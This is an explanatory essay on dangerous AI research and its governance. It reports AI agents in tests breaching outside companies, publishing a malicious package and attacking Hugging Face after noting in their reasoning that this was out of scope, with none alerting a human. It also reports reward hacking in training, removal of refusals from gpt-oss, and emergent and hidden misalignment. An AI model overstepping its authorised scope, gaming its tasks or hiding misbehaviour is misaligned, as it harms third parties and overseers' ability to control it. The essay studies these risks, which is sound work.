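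Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, and Meta's model hacked an outside service. Anthropic's models also breached three organisations in tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of these models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. That may be the most worrying detail of the Irregular cases, since people who install a package from a public library cannot know that they have become part of a test.

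The breaches became public one company at a time, so readers following the news could easily have counted four separate losses of control. Anthropic disclosed its case on 30 July. The OpenAI and Meta cases were public by August, when reporters linked all three cases to Irregular. Google confirmed its breaches only on 18 September.

Because the four cases share a cause, they should count as roughly one in estimates of how often such tests go wrong. They also show that when several developers hire the same supplier, one mistake can expose them all. The longest delay, about two months, came before any of the announcements, between the May tests and Irregular's warning to the developers. During that time, the owners of the breached systems had no reason to suspect an AI test.

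The table lists the Hugging Face case, its forerunner in May and the four Irregular cases. "Notice" means telling the victim, or telling the public if only the date of public disclosure is known.

| Date | Developer | Setting | General cause | Documented harm | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI | Its own training run | Agents misused web access and access codes left in public | Use of strangers' Hugging Face accounts to set up a relay | Over two months to public notice; staff noticed related activity at the time |
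| 8–13 July | OpenAI | Its own ExploitGym tests | Flaws in a shared service, impossible tasks, warnings not followed up | Private data, code and credentials copied from Hugging Face; other outside accounts misused | 1 day to Hugging Face, 2 days to the public |
| April–May | Anthropic | Irregular's tests | Live internet in a supposed simulation | Three organisations breached; malicious package ran on 15 systems | Days, from Irregular's warning to the public |
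| May | OpenAI | Irregular's tests | Same | Outside systems breached | Weeks at most, from Irregular's warning to the public |
| May | Meta | Irregular's tests | Same | An outside service hacked | Weeks at most, from Irregular's warning to the public |
| May | Google | Irregular's tests | Same | Three companies' systems breached | About 7 weeks, from Irregular's warning to the public |

The developer that gave the fastest notice in the table did so after its victim had already disclosed the breach. We can't tell from any of these intervals how quickly a company would admit a breach that nobody else had noticed, or whether the law required any of these companies to report sooner.

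### Bad set-ups, or models that overstep?

Constantin argues that the Irregular breaches were a failure of supplier management. In her view, a model that attacks aggressively after being told it is in an exercise is doing its task, and only the containment has failed. Her argument is mostly persuasive. If an employer tells a locksmith that a house is a film set and it turns out to be someone's home, the employer deserves most of the blame for the break-in.

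The explanation that a model mistook real targets for simulated ones would be less persuasive if the model had seen good evidence that they were real and carried on. These models are skilled at investigating computer systems, and a working company on the live internet differs from a mock-up in many ways. To settle whether this happened, each developer would have to publish the relevant parts of its models' reasoning, as OpenAI allowed METR to do for the Hugging Face case.

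The Hugging Face break-in can't be explained in the same way. It happened on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says the incidents involving Irregular were separate. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face or led them to think it was part of the test. Many wrote in their reasoning, the text a model produces as it works towards an answer, that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

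A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the message board for consent. A third objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the second agent dropped the idea. This was an odd limit to set, given that the request came through a hijacked server, but it shows that the models could apply a limit when something prompted them to consider it. None of the agents tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered doing so.

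So the models overstepped limits they had stated themselves. Faulty set-ups also contributed a lot, and not only by leaving holes in the sandbox. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that the research model had been rewarded for similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the page offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received full credit. In another, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. This kind of probing became more common during at least one training run, as did the more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents.

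That makes it harder to choose between the two readings than it first appears. Badly made training tasks rewarded the model for going around obstacles, badly made test tasks set obstacles it had no legitimate way past, and a badly isolated service gave it a way out. OpenAI fixed only the service on 5 and 6 July, which left the problems with the training and test tasks in place.

OpenAI also reports that agents became as much as 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers' agents use. If that preliminary result holds up, it is good news for customers, but it helps less with the most dangerous tests, which developers deliberately run without those protections. Even with a hundredfold reduction, about seven of every 700 agents that would otherwise have joined an attack would still do so, and one agent was enough to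 find the access codes.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI also describes as separate, give a rough idea of how common overstepping is. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. If those actions had been scattered at random, they would have fallen in about 18 runs, so an agent that overstepped once in a run was apparently more likely to do so again. This fits OpenAI's finding that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. The 8 per cent should not be applied to other models or tests, because the rate depends heavily on how hard the tasks are and what the agents can reach. But the results suggest that the behaviour isn't confined to one unreleased OpenAI model, and Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

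People close to the case differ on how alarmed to be. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told reporters he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, which nobody seriously disputes. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get. "Warning shot" seems right, because hundreds of agents cooperated for days on something many of them had described as off limits, and it was the victim that raised the alarm. "Possibly the last" goes further than the evidence, because the investigation did not examine whether these agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances.

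## Should researchers create dangerous AI capabilities in order to study them?

OpenAI removed its models' safeguards for the July tests, but it did not set out to make the models more dangerous. Other researchers deliberately make models more dangerous, for much the same reason that virologists give for gain-of-function experiments. In 2018 Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, proposed putting newly discovered mutations into H7N9, a bird flu that had killed about 600 of the nearly 1,600 people known to have caught it. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) explains that if the altered virus spread better between ferrets, scientists would know which mutations to watch for in the wild. Similarly, an AI researcher who trains a model to behave maliciously hopes to learn to recognise the danger before it appears in other models.

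A forum post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, reserves the term "gain-of-function" for abilities that no sane person would want an AI system to have. That would exclude hacking, because defenders want that ability too. One reply to the post suggests judging the work by how dangerous the new ability is, which is a better test. The work varies a lot by that test. Switching off safeguards exposes an ability the model already has, worst-case training tries to increase the ability, and training on bad examples changes how the model behaves.

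### Testing with the safeguards off

Safeguards can hide an ability completely. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on the company's questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI removed the refusals before the model's release. They rewarded a copy for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and it kept its general abilities. After further training in biology, the copy scored higher than OpenAI estimated human experts would. Removing the refusals made no difference on hacking tasks, because gpt-oss had never refused those.

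Developers use such results to decide how tightly to restrict a model, and the restrictions can be broad. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model that Anthropic considers safer. But these tests can't give a complete answer in biology. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told the newspaper that nobody can test the whole process because that would mean letting someone build a bioweapon.

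If a copy with its refusals removed leaked, the harm would depend on the original model. A copy of gpt-oss would add little harm, since anyone can already download the model and remove its refusals, but a copy of a closed frontier model would add much more. Removing safeguards can also introduce new faults. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not asked about it.

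### Training a model to be as harmful as possible

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released, so before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know what a determined attacker could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not build such a model but had the skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing needed to train it further. They did that training themselves using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. For biology, they trained it to search the web, answer specialist questions and find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

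The biology training helped, but the hacking training made little difference. OpenAI compared the result with o3, a closed model that it had rated below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the harmful version beat o3 only once, by one point. On tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight competitor. In simulated computer networks, it completed no attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but not for an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

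These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They probably overstate how much the model added to what attackers could already download, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the competing models the same harmful training. But the researchers admit that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got further. They warn that judging each release only by what it adds could let open-weight models become dangerous through a series of small steps.

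They also found that OpenAI had not noticeably weakened gpt-oss at biology by roughly halving some of the biology-related data in its early training, a discouraging result for defenders.

OpenAI kept the harmful versions to itself and published only a general description of the training. Those versions were no better than o3 overall, so a leak in 2025 would probably have done limited damage. A similar exercise on Mythos would produce a model far more worth stealing. This is a problem for worst-case training, whose results are most useful when the model it produces is most dangerous to keep.

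### Training a model to behave badly

Researchers can also study bad behaviour by producing it in a model too weak to do much harm. *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls this the "model organisms" approach, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Researchers produce one part of the feared behaviour in an artificial setting, then gradually make the setting more realistic.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on thousands of programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to praise Nazis, offer dangerous medical advice and give other malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

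At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When someone asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that also appeared when it processed quotations from morally dubious characters, and they called this pattern a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model give malicious answers, and weakening it improved the behavior of misaligned models. They think a model learns to give bad answers by imitating the sort of character who would give them, and then copies that character's other habits.

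Later work supports this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time by strengthening a single internal feature. When they searched a million web documents for text related to such features, they found many stories about villains and domination, which suggests that the characters come from stories like these.

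The effect is often large. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of about 27 to 35 per cent after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the rate in a 70-billion-parameter model from zero to 40.7 per cent. But teaching a model one bad habit does not always make it misaligned more generally. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. Its cheating score rose from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100, but at most 1.4 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

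Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with fewer than 200 examples of secure code, and advised developers to check the data they use near the end of training. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that apparent repairs can leave the problem hidden. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3 per cent when it was told to format its answers as Python code. In other models, even training on 10,000 examples of good conversation after the insecure code did not remove the effect.

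Commercial training also mixes good and bad examples, so passing standard tests is weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a bad behaviour is allowed, to keep the model from learning to be malicious in general. Anthropic has used this method to train its own models. Inoculation prompting too left some hidden misbehaviour, although less when the training resembled Anthropic's.

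If one of these models leaked, it would do little harm, since its malice is obvious and it has no new skills. The method is a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could poison a model with innocent-looking training data, and work on hidden misbehaviour suggests how such a model could pass safety tests. Developers could also produce the same fault by accident, which is a good reason to study it.

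### The 40,000 molecules

The danger in the drug-design experiment published in 2022 came mostly from the idea. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, had a program called MegaSyn that designed possible medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a 2021 conference about how its technology could be misused. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a presentation by the company's chief executive, Ekins, reproduces part of the resulting paper, in which he and his three co-authors wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us."

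The team made MegaSyn reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it, and steered it towards compounds like VX, a nerve agent that can kill a person with 6 to 10 milligrams. Within six hours, it listed 40,000 molecules, including VX, many other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

The authors withheld details of their method from readers but let the journal's reviewers see them. Spiez approved the paper before the authors submitted it, and the editor and reviewers then removed more details. Ekins says the paper came out by accident, before anyone had told the authors.

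Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a program but did not show that the new molecules were toxic. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) dismissed the threat as an "unreasonable spectre", given that the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. He has a point, because someone who wants a nerve agent can choose a known one, and has to make whichever one they choose. However, a new molecule might not appear on the lists that governments use to control dangerous chemicals.

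The team could probably have rewarded a mild side effect, such as nausea, and still shown that reversing the score works. That would have been safer, because it would not have produced a list of possible weapons, but it would also have attracted far less attention. After publication, Ekins heard from the White House and the FBI, and spoke at meetings on chemical weapons control. He still asks whether the paper should have appeared.

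### Is it better not to know?

The main argument for this work is that people can't guard against a danger they haven't measured. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that developers may give a model dangerous abilities without trying to. Such a model is dangerous whether or not its developer tests it. This makes the case for testing stronger in AI than in virology, where a mutation that scientists make in a laboratory might never arise in nature. Yet more than 100 researchers warned in *Science* in February 2026 that developers sometimes release biological AI models without basic safety assessments, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026).

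Researchers also need misbehaving models to test whether a fix works. Without them, Dubiński and colleagues could not have discovered that the fixes were incomplete, and developers might have first learned of the problem from their customers.

Critics argue that the research creates the hazard it is meant to prevent, and that developers have a poor record of containing their tests. In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into the systems of several companies that had not agreed to take part. In Rasmussen's satire, the laboratories boast about how dangerous their viruses are while the viruses keep escaping.

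That record is a good reason to stop testing frontier agents until containment works, but it has little bearing on small models trained on bad medical advice. Those models lack the skill to break out, and in most experiments they have no tools for doing so.

Worst-case training is harder to judge. It seems justified before an open-weight release, because attackers can start the same training as soon as they download the model. The case is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's computers. Outsiders would usually have to steal the weights to train it freely, so the developer may be creating the most dangerous version years before anyone else could.

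### Asking biology's questions before the work begins

Reviewers of a risky biology experiment ask whether there is a safer way to learn the same thing, and in AI research there often is. Wang and colleagues cite work that produced emergent misalignment in a model with only 14 billion parameters, so researchers rarely need to begin with a frontier model. Most of OpenAI's biology questions used harmless substitute tasks, such as working out why an ordinary laboratory procedure had failed. Hacking tests can use imitation networks, provided those networks really have no route to the internet.

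Reviewers also ask who benefits and who bears the risk. OpenAI benefited from the gpt-oss study because the result supported a release it wanted to make, and people who downloaded the model benefited too. If OpenAI had underestimated the danger, the harm would have fallen mostly on people who had no say.

Both the gpt-oss study and the molecule experiment received some outside scrutiny. SecureBio tested OpenAI's harmful version, and Spiez and the journal examined the molecule paper. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also reviewed the testing and agreed that the model had not reached "High", according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). But these reviews came after the researchers had made the harmful model or the list of molecules, so the reviewers could limit what was released but could not prevent its creation.

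The July 2026 US policy does not fill this gap, because it generally does not cover purely computational work. Chan and colleagues propose that AI-enabled biology be assessed before it begins, including for safer alternatives, and reviewed as it continues. Ekins wants a similar assessment of computer-based work on toxic chemicals and pathogens, starting with whether it should be done at all. Neither proposal is binding, and neither would cover a model trained to hack or deceive.

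It would make sense to require approval before researchers increase a frontier model's ability to cause mass harm, or combine such an ability with malicious behaviour. Requiring approval for every experiment with a badly behaved model would overwhelm reviewers with harmless student projects. The reviewers should not work for the developer, though few people outside the industry have the necessary skills. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could eventually provide some qualified reviewers for biology. Hindustan Times reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, so as much as two-thirds of its money could come from companies whose experiments it might have to reject.

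## Who decides whether dangerous AI research is published or shared?

Once a dangerous model, dataset or finding exists, someone has to decide how much of it to share, and with whom. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and research groups, treats openness as a range of options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Choice | What outsiders get | Example |
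|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Everything they need to repeat the work | The revised H5N1 bird flu papers of 2012 |
| Omit details | The finding, but not the full method | The 2022 paper on 40,000 toxic molecules |
| Delay | Everything, but later | OpenAI's GPT-2 language model in 2019 |
| Managed access | Use of the model or data, if they pass vetting | Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Withhold | At most a general description | OpenAI's deliberately harmful versions of gpt-oss |

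Researchers can also publish some parts of a project and withhold others, for example by releasing the paper but not the weights. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains that weights help people who can't afford to train a model, while code helps people who couldn't write it. If researchers withhold both, a skilled team may still be able to reproduce the work from the idea alone. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) uses the term "attention hazard" for research that draws people's attention to a harmful use. Omitting details does little to reduce this hazard, which is why the molecule paper was still risky with its method removed.

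Tests of dangerous knowledge suit managed access because the questions could help train a harmful model. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology requests, is available to AI developers. Biosecurity researchers who want its most sensitive questions must pass extra vetting.

Authors make the first decision, though their employer may review the paper and usually owns the model. Funders often push towards openness. Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical team that discovers serious risks halfway through a project, after accepting a grant that requires it to publish everything. American guidance on federally funded data allows some information to be withheld, since it calls for openness consistent with the "protection of sensitive data", according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Journals and conferences can ask for cuts,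 but a conference may also reject a paper because its authors won't release their data. Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, check them quickly and lightly.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain most if they have the skill to use a discovery but would not have made it themselves. Otherwise they gain little. Defenders benefit only if a fix exists and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

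Disclosing software flaws often does more good than harm, because a company can usually write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Many misuses of AI seem similarly hard to fix. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does.

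They were writing when the main worry was fake text and voices. Defenders can use a model that finds software flaws to write patches, so a short delay followed by wider release makes more sense for such a model than their general conclusion suggests. Their pessimism fits biology better, since some viruses have no vaccine. They also count only effects on security, but a paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders might still be worth publishing if it leads to a new medicine.

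### When any one of many teams can publish

One team's careful decision to withhold a result may not matter if other teams have it too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of teams who all want to do good but judge the consequences independently. If each of N teams has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 20 teams and a 5 per cent chance for each, that is about 64 per cent.

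Real teams read the same papers and talk to one another, so their mistakes are not independent. If all 20 always made the same mistakes, the chance would be back to 5 per cent. The figure for a real field probably lies between the two, but nobody has measured it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. First, the teams can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Second, if they can't talk, each team can allow for the fact that its decision will matter only if it is the most optimistic. In one version of their model, a team on its own should publish whenever it estimates any net benefit, but one of four teams should publish only if its estimated net benefit is at least as large as its typical error. Third, the teams can defer to a group decision, such as a majority vote, even if they privately disagree with it. The biologists who paused gene-splicing experiments before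 the Asilomar meeting did roughly this.

Voting is hard to arrange when a team doesn't know who else has the result and can't ask without revealing it. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a simpler rule, that researchers should ignore the argument that someone else will publish soon and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule guards against excuses, but it goes too far if a rival's paper really is about to appear, because defenders would then be better off with an early warning. Partnership on AI lists a similar upcoming publication as a possible trigger for release.

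A single misjudgement can also keep useful research secret. Bostrom and colleagues note that when any one member of a group can veto a project, the most pessimistic member decides. If a useful paper needs approval from five people or bodies, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocks it is about 41 per cent.

An author needs only one journal to accept a paper. If ten journals each had an independent 80 per cent chance of rejecting a dangerous paper, an author who tried them all would have about an 89 per cent chance of publishing it. Stricter rules at one journal therefore achieve little unless the others adopt them too, whereas an employer or a co-author can often stop a paper alone.

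*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against such conformity on historical grounds, claiming that people who acted without general consent have usually done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. They concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity, but suspect that people remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. Neither side has a proper count of such cases. Even a good count would include few publications that could have helped someone kill millions of people, so it would be a poor guide to the most dangerous research.

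### GPT-2 and Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released bigger versions in stages and the full model in November. By then two master's students at Brown University had built and published their own copy, partly to show that holding back the weights was futile.

Other researchers argued that openness was safer. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that people could study and detect it. The team at first gave its largest version only to researchers who asked by email, then released it to everyone. But the team also showed that an attacker could use a detector to discard the most obvious fakes. The remaining articles were harder to detect, at least until the detector had trained on many of them.

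The students' copy showed that a delay is short when the method is public and training is affordable, but not that a delay is useless. The bigger weakness of OpenAI's plan was that defenders could do little with the extra months, since readers' tendency to believe what they read could not be patched like a software flaw.

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, defenders had many software flaws to fix. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) report that Anthropic began with roughly 50 partners, who by its account found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The paper argues that a pause is worthwhile only if people use it to fix problems. By that standard, the case for restricting Mythos is much stronger than the case for restricting GPT-2 was.

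Limiting access to Mythos still had drawbacks. A model can find flaws faster than people can check and repair them, so the number found overstates how much safer anyone became. Outsiders were using Mythos the day Anthropic announced it, and adding 150 organisations gave intruders more places to try to get in. Anthropic also chose who got early protection. The first partners were organisations with large security teams, while small hospitals had to wait for their suppliers to send patches.

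Governments have begun to take part in these pauses. A June 2026 executive order on cybersecurity asks US agencies to set up a voluntary way for developers to give the government access to some models up to 30 days before release. Trump et al. think 30 days is reasonable for software but far too short for biology, where checking a risk may take months. They would end a biological pause when specific work is complete, such as an audit or an update to the software that screens DNA orders, rather than on a fixed date.

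OpenAI has started a managed-access programme for biology, Rosalind Biodefense, for trusted developers and government partners. Deciding whom to trust is difficult, and choosing by prestige and existing contracts could leave out the public-health laboratories and scientists most likely to face an outbreak. An AI company also has a commercial reason to prolong a profitable restriction, so outsiders need to see the conditions for ending it.

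### Fixing the defence before publishing the attack

Biological vulnerabilities can sometimes be fixed with something like a software patch. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous organism or toxin. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used AI protein-design tools to create altered versions of known toxins on a computer, and some screening software failed to recognise them. The researchers worked with the software's makers to improve it before publishing.

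They then combined several of the choices in the table. The paper describes the weakness and the repair, and a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, vets people who want the sensitive data. Trump and colleagues cite the study as evidence that early warning and a usable test can strengthen screening. The approach suited this problem unusually well because a small number of software makers could repair most of the weakness. It would help much less with a discovery about how a virus spreads, and not at all with a supplier that doesn't screen its orders.

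### Leaving virus data out of a model

Leaving human viruses out of Evo 2's training data made the model poor at predicting the effects of changes to those viruses. Researchers later trained it on some of the missing viruses, but they had no version of Evo 2 trained on the full data to compare it with. They therefore couldn't tell how much ability the exclusion had removed, or how much of it they had restored.

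Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, made that comparison with models that learn from proteins. They trained models of several sizes, some on all the data and some without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving such proteins and barely affected the rest. As the models got larger, the filtered ones improved only about 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins.

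Excluding viral proteins from the training data reduced the models' performance on them, but further training on those proteins restored it, at a cost that many private individuals could afford, even for the largest model. The original loss also varied across virus families, so a good average could hide weak protection against a particular virus. These tests measured prediction, which is well short of designing a working virus, and the results may not carry over to Evo 2, a different and larger kind of model. Still, they suggest that exclusion mainly stops people who use a downloaded model without modifying it, since anyone with modest skills and the missing data can undo it.

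### Grading new data by risk

If public data can undo the safeguard, the next step is to control the data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposes this, and more than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind. A longer version of the proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, which don't correspond to the biosafety levels of biology laboratories.

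| Level | Kind of data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Data linking viruses that threaten animals to traits such as which species they infect | Proof of identity and accreditation |
| 3 | Data linking viruses that infect humans to traits such as spread or severity | Approval of each use, in a secure computing system |
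| 4 | Data on altered human viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity | Screening in advance, with the tightest security |

In the secure systems, researchers would send their code to the data and take away only results that someone had checked. They could not take away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. British health researchers already study patient records this way, though not for training large AI models.

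The proposal covers only newly created data. This is sensible because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, nobody can take back data already on the open web. But the rules would not have stopped anyone from training Evo 2 further on virus genomes that were already public. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the greatest danger to come from data that connect a virus's genes to its behaviour, much of which does not yet exist. They admit that some models can already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do. If that approach keeps improving, the levels will need revision.

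Bloomfield and colleagues propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules, which would apply to companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules and criticise older policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, but their own definitions of the levels use the same phrase. Most of the board's work in writing the rules would be turning those definitions into lists of viruses, measurements and quantities of data.

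*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, asks how it would have worked in early 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help only once officials recognised the outbreak, and the first few weeks may matter most. Scientists would also want to have studied related viruses before the outbreak, when the restrictions still applied.

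Another option is to control access to the tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework from NTI, a security non-profit, that would require stricter checks on users of riskier biological AI tools while trying to keep access fair for legitimate researchers. This could work for a tool that runs on its developer's computers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

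### How well do the existing gatekeepers do?

In September 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) met journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher. According to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, journals screen papers using authors' declarations, expert reviewers and procedures for passing difficult papers to more senior people. The participants also said that definitions differ, many researchers know little about dual-use risks, and authors can take a paper elsewhere. These weaknesses are easy to believe because the people running the system reported them, but the summary gives no figures on how many dangerous papers journals catch or miss.

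In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined what reaches bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and narrowed them to 2,361 with a keyword search. An AI model then scored the titles and abstracts of the newest 1,000 for signs of dual-use risk and governance concerns, and flagged 232.

The 23 per cent figure doesn't apply to bioRxiv as a whole. If the other keyword matches were similar, the model would flag about 550 papers, or 1 per cent of the total, and a flag means only that a paper is worth a second look. The model flagged a paper if it scored high enough on any one of 17 criteria, but its repeated scores weren't consistent enough on any of them to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions. Several criteria also have different names in different parts of the paper. Sharma and colleagues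 didn't check the flags against human experts on a large scale, and they didn't examine the full papers, where the most useful details would be.

The study shows that a preprint server could cheaply flag papers for a person to read before it posts them. It is much less clear whether this would prevent any harm. The server would also have to keep its list of flagged papers private, because people could easily use it to find the most worrying research.

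AI conferences rely heavily on authors to assess the risks of their own work. NeurIPS, one of the largest, announced in 2020 that authors would have to consider the good and bad effects of their work on society. It later moved to a checklist, and by 2025 it was asking authors whether their paper described safeguards for any model or data with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer "no" if they explained why. Such questions may catch an oversight, but researchers rarely have training in risk assessment, as Partnership on AI notes. Conferences also receive papers late, often after the authors have posted them online.

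### What openness is worth

The strongest reason to publish is that other people find mistakes. For example, once the first results on emergent misalignment were public, researchers could test the proposed repairs and find that some only hid the problem.

Openness also lets outsiders see what companies are working on. Shevlane and Dafoe, who are more worried about publication than most AI researchers were in 2020, still count this as a benefit, because people can't hold a laboratory to account for projects they don't know about. Partnership on AI adds that a company can claim to be acting responsibly when it is really protecting its intellectual property, which is hard for outsiders to detect.

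For most AI research, the benefits of publishing easily outweigh the risk, so anyone who wants to restrict a result should have to say what harm they expect and who could cause it. They should also set a date for reconsidering the restriction, as Partnership on AI suggests. Many restrictions stop being useful once defenders have fixed the weakness a result reveals or someone else has published the same result.

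## Which AI research is illegal, and could a secret project be found?

In most countries, very little AI research is illegal, although editors and employers can restrict what researchers share. OpenAI needed no permit to train gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible, and a private individual in the United States with enough money could lawfully do the same. The crimes that might apply mostly concern the data a project uses, where its chips came from, or what someone intends to do with the result.

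### What is already a crime

Possessing sexual images of children is a crime almost everywhere, so nobody can lawfully collect them to train a model. Some developers have probably trained on them without knowing. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train several popular image generators, contained links to more than a thousand confirmed abuse images.

Britain has gone further. Its crime and policing legislation makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to generate such images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Someone who downloads a specially adapted model commits the offence even if they never produce an image with it. The legislation also lets the government authorise developers and child-protection groups to test whether ordinary models can produce this material. Without that exception, a safety team could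 have broken this law by testing its own model thoroughly. Few legislatures have both banned an AI capability and made an exception for the people who test for it.

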